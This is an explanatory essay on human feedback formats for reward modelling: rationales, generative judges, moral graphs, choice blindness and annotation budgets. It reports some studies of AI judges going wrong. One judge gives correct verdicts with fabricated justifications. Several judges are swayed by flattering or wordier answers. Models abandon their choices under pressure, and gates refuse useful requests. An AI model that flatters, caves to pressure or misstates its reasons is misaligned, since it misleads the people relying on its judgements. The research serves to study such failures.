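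Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call preference relations thin because they "contain no information about their origin, justification, or social meaning". Someone who ranks career above relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, but the ranking is the same in both cases. When two communities disagree about free speech and content moderation, each has arguments that the other could answer, but recording only their opposite rankings makes the dispute look like a difference in taste.

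They are nearly as critical of values written as ordinary text, in prompts or lists of principles, because such text doesn't commit anyone to an account of what a value is and can include slogans. So a comment box on the annotation form would not satisfy them.

The practice they object to is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, of which 82% let preferences stand in for values and 79% never defined or described values. The reviewers found the papers by following citations to four works, including Christiano and colleagues' and Ouyang and colleagues' papers on learning from comparisons, so a high share was to be expected.

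### The reply from prediction

A developer can reply that a reward model only has to predict which answers people will choose, so reasons are worth collecting only if they improve the predictions. If annotators also judge pairs like the warfarin answers, in which accuracy and length favor different answers, their choices will show which one matters to them without their having to explain.

Information theory gives one way to measure what a reason adds. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, use the conditional mutual information

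$$I(Z;R\mid S)=H(Z\mid S)-H(Z\mid S,R)$$

where Z is the choice, R the reason, S the prompt with its two answers, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. A reason such as "A has better warnings" brings the uncertainty down to zero, so by this measure it seems valuable. But the click removes the same uncertainty. What a developer needs to know is whether today's reason helps to predict tomorrow's choice, on a new pair that comes without a reason, and this formula doesn't measure that. Training experiments can.

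The reply also leaves out two uses of reasons besides prediction. Edelman and colleagues want people to be able to challenge and revise the values behind a system, which a win rate doesn't let them do. And if most annotators miss a wrong dose, a model that predicts their choices perfectly won't penalize the error. A developer who read fifty comments praising the answer's friendly tone would at least have a warning that nobody had checked the dose.

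### Reasons as an extra training target

The simplest way to use a rationale is to train the policy to write it. Just and colleagues add one term to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}-\gamma\,\log \pi(e\mid x,\;y_w\succ y_l)$$

Here e is the explanation, and γ sets its weight. The policy still learns to favour the winning answer, but also learns to explain why it won.

The researchers took up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, told a language model which answer had won in each pair, and had it write the explanation. In most experiments they used Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same model they then trained. On the first dataset, Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60% of contests against a model trained only by imitation, with GPT-4o as the judge. With explanations, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. In direct contests, the version with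 explanations beat ordinary DPO more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

These gains can't come from anything the annotators thought, because the explanations came from a model, Mistral, that had seen only the answers and the verdict. The answers' length suggests that the gains came from a preference for short answers, which Mistral's explanations introduced and GPT-4o's judgments also reflected. On Orca, the policy trained with explanations wrote answers less than a fifth as long as the DPO policy's, and the researchers report that answers get much shorter when the explanations mention conciseness. General explanations, full of words like "clear" and "concise", also worked faster than detailed ones.

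Bad explanations made the trained policy much worse. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among prompts, the resulting policy won less than 1% of its contests with the policy trained on the original explanations. When they reversed the explanations' meaning, the resulting policy won 10%.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran the test with human-written reasons. Three to five annotators judged each pair and explained their choices, and 6,766 pairs remained for training. The researchers then trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways and scored the resulting models on RewardBench.

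| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Hard chat questions | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for each answer (Bradley–Terry) | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| The verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| An annotator's justification, then the verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |

Human reasons made the predictions worse overall. They raised scores by about two points on hard chat questions, which the researchers consider closest to their training data, but lowered them by six points on mathematics and code. A likely explanation is that the model learned to write like an annotator commenting on a chat, which helps little in checking a proof. The researchers suggest that a model can work out why an answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations, but they warn that the dataset is small and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked.

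### Critiques written before a score

A generative reward model also writes before it decides, but it has no reference text to copy. It reads the prompt and the answers, writes a critique and then scores the answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the scores agree with the annotators' choice, so it can use the critique to work through a calculation if that helps it reach the right scores.

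*HelpSteer3-Preference* compares this method with Bradley–Terry models on a dataset of more than 40,000 human judgements. The best generative models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The best Bradley–Terry models scored 82.4% and 73.7%. Averaging the scores from 32 separate critiques raised the generative models' results to 85.5% and 78.6%.

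The advantage of one or two points may come from the starting model, because the generative models started from a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering, while the Bradley–Terry models started from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers tried to train a generative reward model from the ordinary one and failed. Each critique also takes more than 100 times as much computation as a plain score, which the researchers think makes the method impractical for most policy training.

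Critiques can also be used to revise answers instead of scoring them. *HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion dataset, drew on more than 7,000 annotators. One group commented on how helpful an answer was, and a separate group edited the answer to follow the comments. The researchers trained one model on the comments and another on the edits, so that a chatbot's draft can go through both before the user sees it. A bare preference such as "A is better" could not be used this way because it doesn't tell an editor what to change.

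### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared AI judges' critiques with the reasons human annotators gave for the same pairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. This mismatch was rare in mathematics, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

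*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a critique. A user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters each for a product called Tips. The first answer exceeds the limit and never names the product. The annotators preferred the second answer, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. The critique from o3 cited the first answer's length and the missing name. The critique from o3-mini praised the second answer's emojis and used its heading, "Under 100 Characters", as evidence that the advertisements met the limit.

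The researchers then rewarded judges for their reasons as well as their verdicts.

1. GPT-5 split each annotator's comments into separate points, keeping those that referred to something concrete in the answers.
2. The judge in training wrote its own list of points, most important first, and then its verdict.
3. Another model matched the two lists, pairing each point with at most one point on the other list.
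4. A wrong verdict earned nothing. A right one earned the average precision of the judge's list:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{matches}}\frac{\text{matches among the first } k \text{ points}}{k}$$

where n is the number of points the annotator made. Suppose the annotator made four points, and the first and third items on the judge's list match two of them. The reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the matching items came fourth and fifth, it would be only 0.16, so the judge learns to put the important reasons first.

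The comparison runs used the same data and method but rewarded only the verdict.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

This is the best evidence that human reasons can pass the developer's test, because only the reward differed and the judges improved at choosing between answers they hadn't seen. *HelpSteer2-Preference* probably got a different result because it required the model to reproduce an annotator's sentences. Here the model could reason in its own way, and it received a higher reward when it identified what the annotator had identified. Both benchmarks rely heavily on questions with a correct answer, though, so the gain shows better checking more than better judgment about matters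 of taste.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Before training, the judge made 25% of the points that annotators made. Training on verdicts lowered this to 21%, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. The share of the judge's points that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training, and fell nearly to zero under the combined reward. On creative writing, with different annotators, the combined reward raised coverage only from 24% to 25%, so much of what the judge learned was specific to the first dataset. Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own critique.

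Few datasets include the reasons behind people's choices, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests ways to train a judge model when only some of the data includes them. Of the 164,000 training pairs, only those from HelpSteer3 came with human critiques. Adding a bonus for good reasons on those pairs, while rewarding only the verdict on the rest, worked worse than ignoring the reasons altogether. The researchers succeeded by training a second model on the pairs with human critiques to predict whether the judge's critique would match a person's. They then used its predictions to set the bonus for the other pairs.

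The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, against 61.6% for one trained without the bonus. The paper gives the new judge's average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The difference was larger between chatbots trained with the two judges. Four AI models compared the chatbots' answers and on average preferred the one trained with the new judge 52% of the time and the other 39%, and the rest were ties.

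The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite answers to programming problems, telling it to make only the changes that a critique called for. With the new judge's critiques, 87.2% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% with the other judge's. Gemini is much better at programming than the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the first drafts, so it may have fixed bugs that no critique mentioned. But Gemini did the rewriting for both judges, so the five-point difference is a fair measure of how much more useful the new judge's critiques were.

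### The moral graph

Edelman and colleagues call for an account of how values support one another, which none of these methods provides. The nearest attempt is the moral graph, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Building the graph starts with a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one for advice about an abortion.

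1. A language model interviews a participant about how the chatbot should respond, and keeps asking what matters to them about that response.
2. It sums up the answers as a value, written as a list of things to pay attention to in that situation. For the headache question, one value might be to look for signs of an emergency, and another to notice how frightened the person is.
3. Other participants consider two values for the same situation and judge whether moving from the first to the second would make someone wiser.
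4. The values become points in a graph, and the judgements become arrows towards the wiser value. The chatbot should follow the values that the arrows favour in a given situation.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest although nobody had marked them as experts.

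The trial collected and combined values but didn't train a chatbot on the graph, so it can't show whether the extra structure improves a chatbot's behaviour. Each arrow is also a pairwise comparison. It records that one value was judged wiser than another but, like a click, omits by how much, by whom, and why. Arrows can also form cycles. The graph adds comparisons of stated values, which can apply to requests nobody has judged, whereas a click concerns only two particular answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe structured models of value as still mostly theoretical.

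### How accurate stated reasons are

All of these methods assume that the reason an annotator gives influenced the choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the pairs.

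In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect called choice blindness.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs from Bai and colleagues' dataset. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. They did not object in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

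The 91% comes from an experiment that swapped people's answers, so it is not an error rate for ordinary annotation. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. Some justifications also fitted the person's original choice, which suggests that people partly remembered it. And people notice more swaps when they care about the question. In an earlier study of moral opinions, they caught between a third and a half. But the justifications that followed an unnoticed swap were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write, so a developer can't identify the invented reasons by length or writing time.

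AI judges have a different weakness. Wu had 15 language models choose an answer and explain why, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always objected. For some, objecting depended on having their earlier explanation available. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 1.5% of cases when it had explained its choice, but in 52% when it had given only a letter. Explanations made little difference under open pressure. When told that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the models typically gave up their choice about 91% of the time.

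A critique can also match human reasons perfectly without having caused the verdict. For example, a judge could learn to prefer long answers and, separately, to list the points annotators usually make. The two 2026 experiments on rewarding reasons measure only how well critiques match human reasons.

Another problem with free text is that a model has to interpret it before it can affect training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this step on 49 hand-labelled critiques. GPT-5 mini, the model used for this step in training, judged 42 of them correctly when it could compare the critique's main points with a person's. Without the human reasons, it judged 24 correctly, which is no better than chance.

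Interpretation can also remove the reasons a developer hoped to collect. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to drop general subjective remarks, and they discarded 143 of 350 examples for the creative-writing test because annotators disagreed. These steps make the scoring more reliable, but an annotator who wrote only that an answer "felt kinder" would have contributed nothing, even though kindness may have been the whole reason for the choice.

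Developers can reduce some of these problems by changing the form. Keeping both answers on the screen while annotators write their reasons makes it harder to justify the wrong answer by mistake. Asking them which words or sentences decided their choice leaves less to interpret.

Developers can also test whether a stated reason is true. If an AI judge marks an answer down for a missing warning, the developer can add the warning, change nothing else, and have the judge score the answer again. If the score doesn't change, the missing warning wasn't the reason. With people, the developer can use pairs like the warfarin answers. Annotators who say they chose the headache answer for its accuracy should pick the blunt, correct reply over the long, wrong one. If many of them don't, they either missed the error or had another reason for their first choice. The developer could find out which by giving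 them a reference book and asking again.

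## Choosing a feedback format within a budget

Writing out the reason for a choice takes time that annotators could spend judging more pairs. Whether the reason is worth that time depends on what the developer will do with the labels, so that is the first thing to settle when choosing a format.

1. Name the decision that the labels must support. An order is enough for ranking finished chatbots or picking the best of several drafts. Training a policy also takes information about how much each difference matters, because the policy will give up some improvements to get others.
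2. Pick two or three formats that could support the decision and try them on the same answers. Assign annotators to formats at random, and don't show anyone the same pair in two formats, because the first judgement would influence the second.
3. Record how long each judgement takes. Repeat some of them, both with the same annotator and with different ones.
4. Train a small model on each format, giving every format the same number of annotator hours rather than the same number of labels.
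5. Compare the trained policies as well as the reward models, using new judgements from people who know the subject.

### The same answers in two formats

The feedback format can change which answer is preferred. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 rate single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compare the same answers in pairs. They then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison.

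| Verdicts on the same pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both formats, including ties | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the mismatches involve a tie, as expected when a seven-point scale gives many answers the same score. But where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in more than a third of cases. Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of this is ordinary disagreement between annotators. That can't explain the mismatches in the GPT-3.5 column, where one model supplied both kinds of label.

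In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement. Their annotators rated two answers and then compared them on a six-grade scale, and the grades correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Someone who has just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 will probably prefer the first, so this design hides some of the effect that Bansal and colleagues measured. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

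The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on each kind of label.

| Labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Comparisons without grades | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, with the grade as a margin | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, with the grade as a weight | 92.7 |
| Five ratings per answer | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

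The grades helped only when the loss used them as weights, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Ratings and graded comparisons did about equally well, and using both did slightly better than either alone. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report, so differences of a point are weak evidence.

### Time and agreement

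The time a comparison saves over a rating depends on the task. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, a 2026 study of paintings, a comparison took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating 27.3. For 1,000 paintings with five judgements each, comparisons would take 15 hours and ratings 38. But matching the performance of five ratings took ten comparisons per painting, which raises the comparison time to 30 hours and reduces the saving to 21%. With simple image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between the two formats among eight participants. Both took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading.

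Annotators also spend most of their time reading when the answers are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two answers based on a source document. A plain comparison took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked good and bad passages and ticked reasons for each, it took 455 seconds, or 9% more.

Agreement rates are harder to compare across formats. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.49 on their raw grades, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.88 after they kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs without a clear winner, so the raw figures are the ones to use when comparing formats. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, agreement on the plain comparison was 0.47, while annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages for the same reasons. The marks can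 still be useful, since an annotator who skipped a passage might accept a colleague's criticism of it.

A fairer test is to use each format's labels to predict the same thing, such as which answer a group of pharmacists would choose after checking the doses. This also helps catch cases where annotators agree because they all missed the same error.

### What 500 hours buy

The figures below use the two times that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. I assume a budget of 500 hours and 5% extra time for a grade, though Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported 6% to 10% for naming a sum of money. Written reasons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* ran to about 100 words, which adds 200 seconds at an assumed writing speed of 30 words a minute.

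| Format | Seconds per judgement | Judgements in 500 hours (assumed) | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 419 (measured) | 4,296 | 1.00 |
| Graded comparison | 440 (assumed) | 4,091 | 1.05 |
| Marked passages with ticked reasons | 455 (measured) | 3,956 | 1.09 |
| Comparison with a written reason | 619 (assumed) | 2,908 | 1.48 |

The last column is the number of plain comparisons that one richer label must replace to justify its cost:

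$$v > \frac{t_{\text{rich}}}{t_{\text{plain}}}$$

Here v is the number of plain comparisons that one richer label is worth, and the two t's are the times per judgement. To measure v, a developer can train policies on several quantities of plain comparisons and find the quantity that produces as good a policy as the richer labels do. If, for example, 1,000 richer labels match 1,300 plain comparisons, v is 1.3. That value would justify asking for marked passages but not written reasons.

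The result is very different for quick judgements. If a comparison takes 10.7 seconds, as with the paintings, adding 200 seconds of writing makes each label take about 20 times as long.

Collecting repeated judgements reduces all these quantities. With three annotators per pair, 4,296 judgements cover 1,432 pairs, and dropping about 30% of the pairs for disagreement, as Wang and colleagues did, leaves about 1,000. Monetary costs vary even more between tasks. Bansal and colleagues paid $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 6,000 human labels, or 17 cents each. Assuming the same wage, one of CH-Wang and colleagues' plain comparisons would cost $2.10.

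### From better labels to better policies

A format that produces a more accurate reward model may not produce a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores were much less useful when they trained policies with 17 reward models. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones hardly improved the policy because they came from a different starting model than the policy did.

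Accuracy also depends on whose answers the test uses. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models with different shares of pairs written by the policy itself. The model trained without any such pairs was the most accurate on other chatbots' answers (76%) but the least accurate on the policy's own (59%). The model trained only on the policy's answers scored 63% on other chatbots' answers and 66% on the policy's own. An ordinary benchmark would have ranked the first model highest, yet reward models that were accurate only on other chatbots' answers worked poorly for training the policy. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. A pilot should therefore test reward models on answers from the policy the developer intends to train.

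In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the training method mattered far more than the feedback format. DPO scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard with plain comparisons and 52.9 with weighted grades, both slightly below the original chatbot's 55.7. With the researchers' best reward model, one reinforcement learning algorithm reached 58.6 and another 85.0.

CH-Wang and colleagues' results are more favourable to rich labels. A language model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the passages that annotators disliked, one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Human judges' ratings gave the resulting policy an Elo score (the system used to rank chess players) of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for a policy trained on plain comparisons. By the usual formula, the first policy would win 73% of contests between the two. Its advantage was almost as large when the researchers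 used the same number of training pairs for both. The rich labels took 9% more annotation time, which is very little for a gain of this size.

The test covered only 40 prompts, though, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points. The richer method also had an extra round of training on the rewritten answers, but that round alone brought no improvement. More seriously, the researchers didn't try rewriting without human feedback, so we don't know how much the annotators contributed.

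In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts had 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. Comparing whole groups led to a better policy than comparing pairs in seven of ten sessions. If the formats were equally good, a result at least this favourable to groups would occur 17% of the time. The design suits a pilot, but it needs more participants.

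The format people use to judge answers can also change which reward model performs better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and had people evaluate the picks. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained one. The second difference is small, but because the order reversed, developers should evaluate in more than one format. For the headache question, a pharmacist's check of the doses would be better evidence than ratings or comparisons.

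### AI annotators

AI annotators can fill in five ratings and write a paragraph of reasons in seconds. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison from GPT-3.5, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. Models and prices have changed a great deal since, so a developer needs to measure price and agreement again.

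Human and model labels aren't interchangeable just because their agreement rates are similar. If eleven people each judge correctly 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 75% of the time. Asking one model eleven times may only repeat its mistake. The model's ratings and reasons also tend to share the same bias, so five ratings from it aren't independent.

Wang and colleagues found a sign of such a bias in RewardBench. Their best reward model came within 2.2 points of a leading rival on the difficult chat questions where people had set the correct answers, but fell 11 to 19 points behind on those where GPT-4 had set them. The rival was trained on data that included GPT-4's judgements, so it had probably learned some of GPT-4's preferences. A developer who uses the same AI model to label the training data and to evaluate the chatbot will count that model's preferences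 as quality.

AI judgements also depend on the format. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that an AI judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, four judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons, but gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. Separate scores may therefore be safer than comparisons for AI annotators. But a judge that gave every answer the same score would also be unaffected by such changes, so the developer should check that the scores still separate good answers from bad ones.

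Human labels on a random sample can correct some of an AI annotator's bias. Suppose the annotator prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People also judge a random sample of 500 of those pairs, and the annotator's rate on the sample is 8 points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate for the whole set is then 62%. Medical questions need a separate check because the bias may be different there.

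### Mixing plain and rich labels

Few pairs need the most expensive labels, so a developer can collect plain comparisons for most pairs and save written reasons, specialist ratings or "cannot choose" options for contested or high-stakes ones.

High-stakes pairs are easier to find than contested ones, because the prompt usually shows that a question concerns drugs or self-harm. Finding contested pairs takes a second judgement, because a single click does not identify them and Zhang and colleagues found that a small score gap does not either. A cheaper method is to look for pairs where an AI judge's comparison disagrees with its separate scores, though the disagreement may come from a problem with the judge and not with the answers.

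Using the times from the budget example, suppose every pair gets one plain comparison and a tenth of the pairs also go to three people who write reasons. The tenth, the three people and an equal wage for everyone are assumptions. The average time is 419 + 0.1 × 3 × 619 = 605 seconds per pair, so 500 hours cover about 2,980 pairs. That is slightly more pairs than if every pair got a single written reason, and the important pairs get three. Some of the tenth should be chosen at random, since otherwise the developer would never learn what the selection rule misses.

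Choosing pairs adaptively can also save money. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tests a method that pairs options with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and picks the comparisons expected to be most informative. The method needed far fewer judgements than random pairing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the value of a question also depends on which annotator answers it, and warns that many such methods rely on approximations to the reward model. If the reward model is confidently wrong about a hidden overdose, a method that selects uncertain pairs may never send that case to annotators. Selecting pairs by how much is at stake covers some of these cases.

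Improving the annotation interface can sometimes substitute for collecting richer labels. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that breaks long answers into claims so that annotators can compare them point by point. In a test on 50 pairs, the interface generally made simulated annotators more accurate, whether they were careful or careless.

### Where to reduce the information to one action

A policy has to respond to every prompt, even if only with a refusal or a question to the user. So the conflicts, spreads and priorities in the labels must eventually be reduced to one action, and the developer can decide where this happens.

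If a label records only the combined verdict, researchers can't later study the disagreement behind it. When three annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave a pair grades of −1, −1 and 1, the average rounded to 0 and the researchers left the pair out of training. Such pairs made up 22% of the samples. The researchers could still study the disagreement because they had kept the individual grades.

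If the reward model combines the detailed labels into a single score, the developer keeps the labels and can fit them again with other weights. But the scores may be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' best model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected. By contrast, a model trained on ratings gives scores from 0 to 4, each with a stated meaning.

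The developer can also keep several scores separate until policy training, then combine them using weights or a limit on risk. This lets the developer watch each score during training and see whether safety is falling as helpfulness rises. Changing the balance afterwards requires retraining the policy.

The last opportunity comes when the policy is used. The policy writes several answers, one rule removes those that fail a dose check, and another chooses among the rest by the length the user wants. The developer can record which rule settled each case and can change a rule without retraining. But writing 16 answers takes about 16 times as much compute as writing one, and the rules can only choose from the answers the policy wrote.

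Developers should store individual judgements in as much detail as privacy allows, even if the first reward model uses only the verdicts, because detail lost in the label cannot be recovered later.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

The symptoms below are worth looking for in a pilot. Without one, there is little reason to pay for the remedy.

| What the comparison or score loses | Symptom | Remedy | Main cost of the remedy |
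|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of a difference | Spelling mistakes and dangerous doses get similar score gaps | Sums of money or values on a common scale | People use scales differently and misstate what they would pay |
| Differences that few annotators notice | An even split disappears when an expert judges the pair | More time, reference books or specialists | Higher cost per judgement |
| Indecision | A clear improvement to one answer doesn't settle the choice | "Cannot choose" options with a reason | Annotators may abstain to save effort |
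| Cycles | Repeated judgements keep forming a cycle | A model that can represent cycles | Harder policy training, with little measured benefit so far |
| Who judged, and by what standard | People disagree with each other but repeat their own choices | Annotator codes, recorded context and rankings of three or more answers | Privacy risks and repeated judgements |
| Influence of other answers on the screen | Adding a third answer raises another answer's share of the choices | Randomly varied sets of answers | Extra judgements |
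| Patterns across many answers | Each answer looks acceptable, but similar users get different treatment | Comparisons of whole policies, or a constraint | Someone must define which cases should match |
| Separate qualities | A friendly tone or extra length makes up for errors | Several ratings or a checklist | Overlapping ratings, missing items and disputed weights |
| Strict priorities | Enough helpfulness outweighs a safety failure | A gate or a limit on risk | Refusals of useful requests, and rare risks that are hard to measure |
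| Reasons | Correct verdicts don't carry over to new cases | Reasons tied to passages in the answer | Writing time, and reasons that didn't cause the choice |
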